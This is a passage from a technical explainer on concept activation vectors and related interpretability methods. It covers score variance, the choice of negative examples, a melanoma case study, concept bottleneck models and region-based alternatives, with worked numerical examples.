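| 400 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

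When the concept has no effect on the output, the sensitivity gets closer to zero with more examples, but its sign keeps changing. Few real sensitivities average exactly zero, but when the average is close to zero, the sign takes many examples to settle. With *μ* = 0.01*σ*, *p* reaches 0.977 only at *N* = 40,000.

Averaging over many images doesn't solve this, because they all share one CAV and the signs of their directional derivatives change together. For example, if the rest of the network is linear, a neutral concept gets a TCAV score of 1 in half of the draws and 0 in the other half.

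Wenkmann and Garreau support this explanation with measurements rather than a proof. They used groups of adjectives as concepts and tested one layer of a BERT model that classifies film reviews. With logistic regression, the variance of the CAVs fell by almost 80% as *N* rose from 10 to 300, while the standard deviation of the TCAV score fell only from 0.24 to 0.15, according to their fitted curves. With the difference of means in the same layer, the score's standard deviation fell from 0.21 to 0.04 and did not appear to level off. The plateau is common in their results but does not always occur.

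### Many vectors or one

Kim and colleagues average the scores from many CAVs, a practice that Schnoor and colleagues call Multi-TCAV. With *s* independent sets of examples, the average has 1/*s* of the variance of a score from one set. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed that the variance fell when they divided 2,000 random images into more sets. They recommend many runs of modest size for TCAV scores, and a single large run for vectors that will steer a model or remove a bias.

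But splitting the examples makes each vector less accurate. For an image with *μ* = 0.1*σ* and 500 examples in total, a single vector gives a positive vote 98.7% of the time, with a variance of 0.013. Five vectors from 100 examples each give an average vote of 0.84, with a variance of 0.027. Splitting reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 for a neutral concept, but for this image it roughly doubles the variance and moves the score towards 0.5.

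α-TCAV instead learns one vector from all the examples and replaces the sign of each sensitivity *S* with a smooth vote:

vote = Φ(*κS*/*τ*)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of *S* between draws, and *κ* sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. The score for a class is the average vote. An image whose gradient is zero gets a vote of 0.5, so a concept that doesn't affect the output no longer looks like one that lowers it.

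For a difference of means, one can estimate *τ* by taking the dot product of each example's activations with the image's gradient. *S* is the mean of these dot products for the concept examples minus their mean for the negative examples, and *τ* is the standard error of that difference. With 50 examples per group and a standard deviation of 1 in each, *τ* is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for *κ*:

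- *κ* = 1 makes the vote a calibrated probability. It is the probability that the sensitivity would be positive with unlimited data, if all values were equally plausible beforehand.
- *κ* = 1/√(*s* − 1) gives the same average score as Multi-TCAV with *s* sets.

With a single sharpness *α* = *κ*/*τ*, where *τ* = *σ*/√*N*, these become *α* = √*N*/*σ* and *α* = √(*N*/(*s* − 1))/*σ*. The table shows the results of applying both to three images with *τ* = 0.2.

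| Sensitivity | Ordinary vote | Calibrated vote | Vote matched to five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| −0.02 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The matched version never has a higher variance than Multi-TCAV if the sensitivities follow the normal model and *τ* is known. For any given vector computed from all the data, the matched version equals Multi-TCAV's average score, so it removes the noise from splitting the data. This weakens the advice to spread a fixed budget over many runs, although in practice researchers have to estimate *τ*.

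### A neutral concept under each score

If *μ* = 0, then *S*/*τ* follows a standard normal distribution. For any number *u* between 0 and 1, the calibrated vote is below *u* when *S*/*τ* is below Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*u*), which happens with probability *u*. The vote is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12.

| Score for one neutral image | Variance | Standard deviation |
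|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated vote | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| Multi-TCAV, five sets | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| Vote matched to five sets | 0.032 | 0.18 |

None of these variances depends on *N*. The calibrated vote has a third of the ordinary vote's variance, but it doesn't settle at 0.5 with more data, because *τ* shrinks as fast as the sensitivity does. The calibrated vote exceeds 0.95 in 5% of draws, similar to the false positive rate of a significance test at the 5% level. With a fixed *α*, the vote for a neutral concept would settle at 0.5, but votes for weak effects would also stay close to 0.5, however much data there was.

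Like the ordinary score, the smooth vote doesn't measure how much a concept matters, because smaller gradients shrink *S* and *τ* equally. With enough examples, a tiny effect gets a vote close to 1.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on bird photographs with labelled attributes. They kept the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and trained a new final part to recognise the species, repeating this three times. They then computed scores for ten attributes and ten species from 40, 160 or 400 examples, drawing the examples 250 times for each combination.

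Ordinary TCAV scores varied most between draws, and scores from the matched version of α-TCAV varied least. The matched version had almost the same average as Multi-TCAV, and the calibrated version ranked the concepts almost exactly as ordinary TCAV did. In this test, smoothing made the scores more stable without changing which concepts ranked highest.

The researchers also compared each score with the signs of the sensitivities along two reference vectors. The pooled vector was the difference of means over all the reference images. It partly represents species, because some species have an attribute more often than others. The balanced vector averaged the differences within each species, which reduces that effect. The calibrated version agreed best with the pooled vector, while the matched version generally agreed better with the balanced one.

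For some of the smooth scores, the error against the balanced vector rose slightly with more examples, because the extra data brought the CAV closer to the pooled vector instead.

### The choice of negative examples

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) points out that, as the number of examples grows, a difference of means approaches the average activation for the concept minus the average for the negatives. The choice of negatives therefore affects the vector however many examples there are.

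Suppose neuron 1 responds to stripes and neuron 2 to any pattern. Striped fabrics then give activations of (1, 1), dotted ones (0, 1) and plain ones (0, 0). The vector for "striped" is (1, 1) if the negative examples are plain fabrics and (1, 0) if they are dotted, and each vector separates its own examples perfectly. If a class output depends only on neuron 2 and rises with it, its gradient points along (0, 1), so the TCAV score for "striped" is 1 with the plain negatives and 0 with the dotted ones.

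Some experiments in *Concept Activation Vectors* used pure noise as the negative examples for "blue". A vector learned this way may partly represent whatever distinguishes a photograph from noise.

Repeated runs don't reveal this problem. If a researcher trains 500 CAVs against batches from the same pool of photographs, all of them reflect that pool, and a t-test on their scores measures only the variation between batches. The researcher has to repeat the analysis with a different kind of negative example or a different collection to see how the choice affects the results.

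### Two probe datasets for one network

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison for a network that recognises places. It used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, both part of Broden.

They first fitted a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the labelled objects in an image. For "hockey arena", the most important objects were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard in ADE20k, and a plaything and a road in Pascal. For "corn field", the Pascal explanation included a dog and a tyre.

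They also labelled 123 neurons with Network Dissection, once with each collection. About half got very different labels (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that neurons with several meanings explain this, because only seven of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both labels within a single collection. But a neuron can hardly score well for a concept that is rare in the collection. The neuron for pool tables and horses could respond to both and still score zero for pool tables if Pascal has almost no images of them.

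Finally, they used logistic regression to compute CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087, or an angle of about 85 degrees. The highest similarity was 0.267, for "ceiling", and three concepts had slightly negative values. Two random vectors in a layer of this size (512 neurons) typically have a similarity of about 0.04 or −0.04.

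This is strong evidence that good detection doesn't guarantee a reproducible direction. It is weaker evidence that the different collections caused the mismatch, because Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report the similarity between vectors from two halves of the same collection. Classifier vectors can also differ because each cancels out different noise, so vectors computed as differences of means might have agreed better. Testing whether a vector learned from ADE20k detects its concept in Pascal would help.

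Dogs appear in 12% of images in the Pascal collection but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a probe dataset suits a network. They retrained only the network's last layer, using the probe dataset, to imitate the original predictions. The retrained network reproduced 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier tested on images from its own dataset, the figure was 89.3%. They treat each figure as an upper limit on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation from that dataset could capture.

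They recommend probe datasets that resemble the network's training data. The explanation then applies to the images the network normally handles, but the examples may share the training data's accidental associations, such as the link between red and triangles in the E2 version of Elements.

### Manipulated examples

Someone who wants a particular explanation can also choose or alter the examples to get it, as He and colleagues did with the images for "dotted".

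Schnoor and colleagues consider a worst case in which the attacker controls the vector. Their attack searches for a vector that makes the sensitivities for each class's images positive or negative, as the attacker chooses. They demonstrated it on three classes in a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs, and the distribution of sensitivities shifted with the chosen signs.

Such a vector is not hard to find in a large layer. If the images' gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as images, then for any chosen pattern of signs there is a vector that produces it. But the attack doesn't show that a plausible set of example images would yield that vector. The vector also may not detect the concept, in which case testing it on new labelled examples could expose the manipulation.

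Wenkmann and Garreau describe two methods that Soni and colleagues proposed in 2020 to make CAVs more robust. Adversarial CAV makes small changes to the concept examples, designed to mislead a network, which makes the vectors more stable. Orthogonal Adversarial CAV adds a step to separate the concept more clearly from the negatives. This step is similar to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes from one vector its component along another. With either method, a vector would still depend on its probe dataset, because the altered images come from the same collection.

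## Why the properties of the vector decide what a score means

Suppose that a CAV for "striped" gives the class "zebra" a TCAV score of 0.9, and that this score differs clearly from the scores of random vectors in a t-test. The score only describes how the output responds to tiny steps along the CAV, and the t-test only shows that vectors from random images behave differently. The conclusion that the network relies on stripes to recognise zebras requires five further premises.

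### From a high score to a claim about the network

1. **The vector detects the concept in new examples.** If it can't tell striped images from plain ones, the output's response to it is no evidence about stripes. The check is accuracy on held-out images, ideally of the kind the network will have to classify.
2. **The vector represents that concept and no other.** If it is entangled with "animal", meaning that it also ranks animals above other things, the zebra output may be responding to the animal part. Researchers can check whether its similarities to other vectors make sense, and test it on images that separate the two concepts, such as striped shirts and plain cows.
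3. **The result holds in other layers and positions.** The check is to compute CAVs in several layers and to plot how much weight each vector gives to each part of the image.
4. **Other examples would give the same result.** New random draws test part of this. The rest requires a different kind of negative example or a different image collection.
5. **A small local effect is a sign of actual reliance.** To test this, researchers can add or remove the stripes themselves, or make a large change to the activations, and rerun the network.

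If a check fails, the score supports a narrower claim, for example about one layer, or no claim at all. The failure doesn't show that the network ignores stripes, and passing another check doesn't make up for it.

### The melanoma study

Nicolson and colleagues applied most of these checks to the diagnosis of melanoma, a skin cancer. Yan and colleagues had used CAVs for skin cancer in 2023, but in a single layer and with data that were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues set up a similar case. They further trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise melanomas in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranked a random melanoma above a random lesion that was not a melanoma 91% of the time.

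They computed vectors for 15 concepts. Twelve were clinical features that experts had labelled in another collection, derm7pt, such as regular and irregular streaks. The other three were possible confounders, features of the photograph that might mislead the network: a ruler, dark corners left by a round aperture, and blacked-out borders. For each concept they used 70 positive images and trained 30 vectors, each with a different sample of negative images.

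The classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random images as the negatives, where guessing would give 50%. Their vectors barely detect the concepts, so they fail the first check. This may be because random photographs of lesions often show the same features.

The experts had labelled each feature as regular, irregular or absent, so Nicolson and colleagues tried using the images labelled "absent" as negatives. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but this was still well below the 80–90% for the confounders, which are probably simpler to detect.

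Switching to random negatives also changed what the vectors represented. Before the switch, vectors for opposite features were often the most similar pairs, although they should point away from each other. "Regular vascular structures", for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the opposites shared their negative examples.

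A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose visible vascular structures add a vector *s* to the activations, regular ones add *k* as well, and irregular ones subtract it. With "absent" images as the negatives, the two differences of means are *s* + *k* and *s* − *k*, and their dot product is

(*s* + *k*) · (*s* − *k*) = |*s*|² − |*k*|²

This is positive whenever *s* is longer than *k*. Both vectors then mostly represent "vascular structures are visible", so a high score for either can't show that the network responds to whether the structures are regular. Using the irregular images as the negative examples for "regular" would cancel *s* and leave 2*k*.

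These vectors therefore fail the requirement to represent only the named concept. They also depend on which negative examples are chosen, which contradicts the premise that other examples would give the same result.

The TCAV scores still looked convincing, because for many clinical concepts they were significant in repeated tests and agreed across layers with either kind of negative. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues rejected both sets of scores because neither set of vectors reliably represented the clinical concepts. A researcher who had checked only significance and agreement between layers might have concluded that the network reasons like a dermatologist.

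Consistent and plausible scores can come from a fault that all the vectors share. If the images with irregular streaks show melanomas more often than the negative images do, the "irregular streaks" vector contains part of the direction for melanoma itself. A step along the vector in any layer then raises the melanoma output, even if the network never uses the streaks. Drawing more sets of negative images wouldn't reveal this, because all 30 vectors are computed from the same positive images. Computing the vectors from melanomas with and without irregular streaks would largely remove the melanoma component.

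The confounders passed the accuracy check, but two had problems with position or layer. The vector for dark borders gave most weight to the top of the image, although borders can appear on any side. Nicolson and colleagues retrained the confounders' vectors on images randomly flipped horizontally or vertically. This made the classifiers more accurate and produced significant scores in more layers. The uneven weights hardly changed, which suggests the network itself encodes dark borders unevenly.

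The ruler's score was above the random level in one layer and below it in a later one. The classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one layer over the other. The scores for dark corners suggested that the network was sensitive to them, but the scores varied widely between draws. A more direct test would be to add dark corners to photographs and see whether the diagnosis changes.

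### Expected properties can still mislead

One objection is that none of this is surprising. Later layers represent more complex features than earlier ones, concepts that occur together should have similar vectors, and a vector with separate weights for each position can favour one side.

Nicolson and colleagues agree that these properties are not necessarily unexpected, but reply that they can still cause misleading explanations. The melanoma study supports this view, because we can know that layers represent different aspects of a ruler without knowing whether rulers make the network more or less likely to diagnose melanoma.

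They don't conclude that researchers should stop using CAVs, since a vector with a known dependence on position can be useful. But almost none of the CAV papers they reviewed in medical imaging and computer vision had checked for these properties, and the few that had did no more than compute CAVs in several layers.

### Faults that pass into bottleneck models

Many methods use concept vectors as components and inherit their faults. One example is a kind of *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts a list of concepts from an input and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Training such a model from scratch requires concept labels for the training images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by converting an existing network:

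1. Train an SVM for each concept on 50 pairs of images, which can come from another dataset, and take its CAV, *c*.
2. Replace the activations *a* of each input with one score per concept, *a* · *c* / |*c*|².
3. Train a sparse linear model to predict the class from these scores.

A linear model using eight concepts from derm7pt classified skin lesions with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. The model associated irregular streaks with malignant lesions and regular streaks with benign ones, as doctors do. But the melanoma study shows that vectors from the same collection can give medically plausible results without representing their concepts.

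The bottleneck was less successful on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With 170 concepts it was 52% accurate, compared with 70% for the original network. A hybrid version reached 68% by adding a second linear model that uses the activations directly, but the concepts don't explain that model's contribution.

An entangled vector gives wrong concept scores. Suppose neuron 1 responds to red and neuron 2 to triangles, and the vector for "red" is (1, 0.75). A red square, at (1, 0), gets a "red" score of 0.64, and a blue triangle, at (0, 1), gets 0.48. A large weight on "red" in the final model could therefore mean that the model uses shape. Deleting that weight to stop the model from using colour would also remove some of its information about shape.

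*Concept Bottleneck Models*, the 2020 paper that introduced the original method, warns that high probe accuracy is necessary but not sufficient when reading concepts from an existing network, because even a good probe doesn't show how to change one concept in the activations without changing others.

Good class predictions don't show that the concepts are right. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, the resulting models were almost as accurate as models with the same number of named concepts.

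This is possible because enough scores can reveal the original activations, whatever the vectors mean. For example, the arbitrary vectors (1, 2) and (1, −1) turn the activations (4, 2) into the scores 8 and 2. Solving

*a*<sub>1</sub> + 2*a*<sub>2</sub> = 8 and *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub> = 2

gives (4, 2) again, so the final model can make the same prediction as the original network. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if all activations lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, *m* random vectors are almost certain to be enough for this. A layer with thousands of neurons may need far fewer vectors than neurons.

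They then tested the vectors directly on Elements, the dataset of computer-generated shapes. The task was to sort single objects into 36 classes. The vectors came from four kinds of images. The last two columns compare a final model trained on the concept scores with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| Images used to learn the vectors | Concept accuracy, same kind of images | Concept accuracy, task images | Class accuracy, trained model | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
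|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The vectors learned from abstract patterns reached 98% accuracy on held-out images, the usual test, but did much worse on the objects they were supposed to describe. Their average cosine similarity to the true directions was only 0.47. Training masked the problem because the model learned to use the faulty scores. The vectors in the second row had a similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, so their low concept accuracy probably comes from misplaced thresholds.

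Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task images. They train a classifier to distinguish the probe dataset's activations from those of the task images. The concept vectors transferred worse when the classifier could distinguish the two more easily, with a correlation above 0.9.

Faulty labels can cause the same problem. Some methods have another model label the task images, and its errors may follow a pattern. If it marks "boat" wherever there is water, for example, the vector partly represents water. Random errors tend to cancel out. With 25% of the labels flipped at random, the vectors were still 98% accurate. With labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, the fixed rule got 4% of the classes right, barely more than guessing, while the trained model got 100%.

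### Removing a misleading cue

Researchers also use CAVs to make a network stop relying on a spurious cue, such as a watermark that happens to be more common in one class. Delzer and Bender tested two such methods. The first, P-ClArC, inserts a step that replaces the activations *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − [(*a* − *z*) · *v*]*v*

where *v* is the cue's vector, rescaled to length 1, and *z* is the mean activation of images without the cue. All images then have the same component along *v*, so later layers can't use it to tell them apart.

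Suppose neuron 1 responds to the cue and neuron 2 to a real sign of the class, with *a* = (2, 3) and *z* = (0, 1). Using the correct vector, (1, 0), gives (0, 3), which removes the response to the cue and leaves the response to the real sign unchanged. Using an entangled vector, (0.8, 0.6), gives (−0.24, 1.32), which also reduces the response to the real sign by more than half.

The second method, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with the kind of penalty that Pahde and colleagues used against timestamps. It penalizes the squared conceptual sensitivity, so it reduces the local effect that TCAV measures.

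Delzer and Bender applied both methods to small image classifiers trained on scarce and heavily biased data. In most cases, the groups that broke the link between cue and class had only eight training images and two validation images each. They also tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds edited images to the training data instead of using a concept vector. For example, an edited image can show a face with a bolder watermark but the same expression.

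The table shows the average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue, with the accuracy for the worst combination in brackets. In the first tissue dataset, each hospital's images came almost entirely from one class, while in the second this was true of only one hospital.

| Task (cue) | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51% (2%) | 79% (37%) | 80% (54%) | 95% (88%) |
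| Smiling (watermark) | 51% (7%) | 66% (28%) | 69% (33%) | 80% (51%) |
| Blond hair (gender) | 73% (38%) | 74% (39%) | 75% (56%) | 79% (52%) |
| Cancer in tissue, first dataset (hospital's colouring) | 55% (9%) | 72% (63%) | 81% (69%) | 79% (46%) |
| Cancer in tissue, second dataset (hospital's colouring) | 75% (42%) | 82% (65%) | 75% (55%) | 75% (36%) |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 73% (48%) | 77% (67%) | 80% (67%) | 84% (67%) |

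Both methods usually helped but rarely removed the bias completely. Delzer and Bender suspect that eight images are often too few to find the cue's direction, and that the vector may be entangled with features the network needs. The type of vector also mattered. On the follicles, P-ClArC reached 77% with an SVM's vector and would have reached 81% with a difference of means if all other settings had stayed the same.

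The best layer was hard to predict. For blond hair, P-ClArC worked best at layer 4 in one version of the dataset and at layer 6 in another, even though both versions had the same cue. In the second version, Delzer and Bender's procedure chose layer 1 based on the validation images, and so selected a worse model.

The results for RR-ClArC don't settle whether a small local effect is a good sign of how much a network relies on the cue. If a network still follows the cue after training with the penalty, the vector may have missed part of the cue, or the output may still respond to larger changes. The researchers may also have picked poor settings, as they did for the smiling faces when they used automatically generated labels for the cue. The model they selected reached only 57%, but another of the 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the model trained with the true labels.

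CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets in the full comparison. However, unlike the other methods, it had help from a second network, trained on balanced data, which judged whether each edited image still belonged to its original class.

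## A concept as a region of activation space

A vector represents a concept well only if a hyperplane can separate the concept's examples from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that there is little reason to expect a network's activations to be arranged that way. The last step of a classifier usually computes each class score as a weighted sum of activations, so an accurate network has to make its classes linearly separable in the layer before. But the network isn't trained on labels for "striped", a property that several classes share. It can separate zebras, tigers, cows and lions from one another without making the striped animals linearly separable from the others.

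### Why no vector works in layout B

In layout B, the two-neuron example from the first section, the animals are at the corners of a square. The table shows each animal's score for each class, calculated with made-up weights. For example, the zebra score is neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 4, and the cow score is neuron 2 − neuron 1.

| Animal | Activations | Zebra score | Tiger score | Cow score | Lion score |
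|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (4, 4) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiger | (0, 0) | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Lion | (4, 0) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The network classifies every animal correctly, because each gets its highest score for its own class. But no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. For any vector *v*, the dot products of the zebra and the tiger with *v* add up to *v* · (4, 4), and so do those of the cow and the lion. If both striped animals were above a threshold and both plain ones below it, the striped total would be larger. The difference of means doesn't give a direction either, because both groups have a mean of (2, 2).

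In this example, TCAV can't show "striped" counting in favour of both zebra and tiger, whichever vector is used for the concept. The gradient of the zebra score is (1, 1) and that of the tiger score is (−1, −1), so a step that raises one score lowers the other.

### Concept density

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure instead whether an activation is closer to the positive or the negative examples. They use a *kernel*, a function that turns the distance *d* between two points into a measure of closeness, such as

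closeness = *e*<sup>−*d*²/8</sup>

This is 1 when the points coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The *concept density* at a point is

average closeness to the positive examples − average closeness to the negative examples

In layout B, the zebra's squared distance is 0 to itself, 32 to the tiger and 16 to each plain animal. The density at the zebra is therefore

(1 + 0.018) / 2 − (0.135 + 0.135) / 2 ≈ 0.37

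The tiger also gets 0.37, and the cow and the lion get −0.37. The density is zero wherever either neuron's activation is 2. The region with positive density is made up of the upper right and lower left quarters of the sheet, one around each striped animal.

Computing the density requires comparing each new activation with every example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar usually train an SVM with the same kernel, which compares the activation only with its support vectors. The concept activation region is the part of the space that this classifier labels positive.

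The density's gradient can serve as a local concept vector. It is about (0.06, 0.06) at the zebra and (−0.06, −0.06) at the tiger. At each animal, its dot product with the gradient of that animal's class score is positive, so "striped" now counts in favour of both classes. Heatmap methods can use the density in place of a class score to show which pixels moved an image towards the concept. For some birds, these heatmaps highlighted pixels outside the body part that the concept described.

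Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole activation space changes no distances, so it changes neither the density nor the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this for every kernel that depends only on distance. This gives regions an advantage over single neurons, whose matches with concepts mostly disappeared when Bau and colleagues rotated the axes. The advantage over a difference of means is smaller, because that vector rotates with the space and so gives the same sensitivities. The guarantee doesn't cover rescaling. If one neuron's activations became ten times as large and the next layer compensated, the network would give the same answers, but the distances would change and the region could too.

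### The TCAR score and its tests

The region's counterpart to the TCAV score is the TCAR score:

TCAR score = (images of the class whose activations are in the region) / (all images of the class)

If nine out of ten zebra photographs have activations near (4, 4) and the tenth has activations at (1, 4), the score for "striped" is 0.9. A similar score compares two concepts by dividing the number of images in both regions by the number in at least one.

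Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on three networks, one each for classifying handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. The concepts included "loop" for digits, types of abnormal heartbeat, and 112 visible attributes of birds. They trained each concept classifier on 200 positive and 200 negative examples, because accuracy on the digits stopped improving at about that number.

Region-based classifiers detected the concepts substantially more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers. One reason is that later layers often have fewer neurons, which makes it harder for a hyperplane to separate points. In the digit network, the last layer before the output had only five neurons. In a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on birds, the gap in that layer was small, at 89% for regions and 87% for linear classifiers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained the two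 kinds of classifier with different procedures, which may account for part of the difference.

A classifier can detect a concept accurately even if the concept isn't built into the geometry of the activation space. In the digit experiment, the digit determines the concept, so every 8 counts as having a loop. If the network puts each digit in its own cluster, a flexible classifier can learn "loop" as a list of clusters, and could probably learn an arbitrary group such as 0, 3 and 4 just as well. The researchers' classifiers did beat ones trained on shuffled labels, but shuffling labels across individual images gives different labels to images in the same cluster. A better control would assign whole digits to made-up concepts.

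A concept vector may still work less well when the boundary is more complex. Walker measured the complexity of the boundary between each pair of digits in another small network. The more complex the boundary, the less a small step along the concept vector raised the target digit's score.

### What the comparison with TCAV measures

Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the scores with human annotations. For each pair of class and concept, they calculated the share of the class's examples that have the concept. They then calculated the correlation between these shares and each score across the pairs.

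| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR reflects the true association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. For example, TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings and missed the curves in the digit 2.

This benchmark suits TCAR by design. TCAR measures the share of a class's examples that fall in the concept's region, and the benchmark compares this with the share that actually have the concept, so any accurate detector will do well. For digits, the true share is always 0 or 1, so a correlation of 1.00 is evidence of little more than accurate classifiers.

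A TCAV score measures how a concept affects the model's output, so the score of yellow wings for the class "crow" can be high even if no crow in the dataset has yellow wings. Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the last layer before the output. Pfau and colleagues explained that even meaningless vectors tend to score close to 0 or 1 at that layer.

TCAR can't show that a network uses a concept. In the first section's example, where a layer encodes stripes but the output ignores them, every zebra would be in the region for "striped", so the TCAR score would be 1.

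A fairer test of regions against vectors would compare TCAR with the share of a class's images that fall on the positive side of the CAV's hyperplane. To compare measures of how much a network uses a concept, one could take a network whose reliance on each concept is known and compute sensitivities both with the gradient of the density and with a CAV.

In the paper's main application, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel, which makes each region a half-space with a CAV as its normal. They studied a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, trained on the records of 171,942 men. Doctors grade these tumours from 1 to 5, and even without curved regions, the classifiers recognised each grade with 90–100% accuracy in the last layer before the output. Patients with higher grades also had higher predicted mortality.

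They describe the network as having rediscovered the grading system, but the grade is a simple function of two tissue scores that the network receives as inputs. Scores of 3 and 4 give grade 2, for instance, and the reverse order gives grade 3. The layer may only have kept enough of its input for a classifier to compute the grade.

### Polytopes: regions drawn by the network

A concept activation region depends on labelled examples, whereas Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, study regions that follow from the network's weights. Many networks replace a neuron's negative values with zero, so each neuron is either on or off. The border between on and off is a hyperplane in the activation space of the previous layer. The neurons in all later layers together divide a layer's activation space into *polytopes*, which are shapes with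 flat sides. Within one polytope, none of these neurons switches on or off, so the rest of the network is exactly linear there (apart from added constants).

Each polytope has a code, with a 1 for each later neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. In layout B, suppose one neuron in the next layer switches on when neuron 1 exceeds 2, and another when neuron 2 exceeds 2. The codes are then 11 for the zebra, 00 for the tiger, 01 for the cow and 10 for the lion. "Striped" covers the polytopes 11 and 00, whose borders are the lines where the concept density is zero.

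Black and colleagues were looking for an account of something that directions leave out. If a direction alone determined the meaning, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant would change only the strength of a concept. In practice, scaling up the activations for a photograph of a cougar made the network see a cheetah. They derived three predictions from the polytope view and found support for two of them, with only partial support for the third:

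- **Small regions have one meaning.** They clustered activations from GoogLeNet and GPT-2, and most clusters had a single theme, such as one kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the on-off codes also worked. But when they used NMF to find directions in the same kind of data, these also had mostly one meaning.
- **Borders separate different things.** In a trained image network, the space between images of different classes contained more borders per unit of distance than the space between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.
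- **Dense borders mark where a direction stops being valid.** When they scaled activations down, the activations crossed a dense shell of borders. When they scaled them up, the predicted class often changed where borders were sparse, which the theory did not predict.

The clear advantage of polytopes over other regions is that their borders mark where the later layers change how they process an activation. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so researchers still have to group them. Black and colleagues say they are not sure that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

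### Gaussian regions in language models

A more practical way to find regions is to fit them to the activations. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a method from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analysers. It describes the activations as many overlapping clouds, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around its own centre. An activation in cloud *k* has the form

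*a* = *μ<sub>k</sub>* + *W<sub>k</sub>z* + noise

where *μ<sub>k</sub>* is the centre, the columns of *W<sub>k</sub>* are a few directions in which that cloud varies, and *z* says how far to move along each. For example, if zebras have their centre at (4, 4) and vary along (1, −1), a zebra at (4.5, 3.5) is the centre plus 0.5 times that direction. Another cloud can vary along different directions. The method learns the centres and directions together by making the observed activations as probable as possible. It then calculates how likely each activation is to come from each cloud.

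Shafran and colleagues fitted clouds with ten directions each to activations from two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two of Gemma 2 2B. Each fit used 100 million activations and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered broad themes such as film genres. Moving activations towards the centre of the film-genre region promoted words for genres in general, while moving them along its individual directions promoted words for narrower groups such as fantasy or television series.

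One concept could span several regions. "Emotions", for instance, covered neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings. A language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found a shared theme with at least one neighbour in 61% of cases and with all three in 20%. The paper gives no figure for randomly chosen regions, so it's hard to say how much of this similarity is due to closeness.

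### Regions against sparse autoencoders

An SAE needs many vectors to rebuild an activation, while the mixture mostly needs one centre and one local shift. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting each part by its length. The share was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the SAEs.

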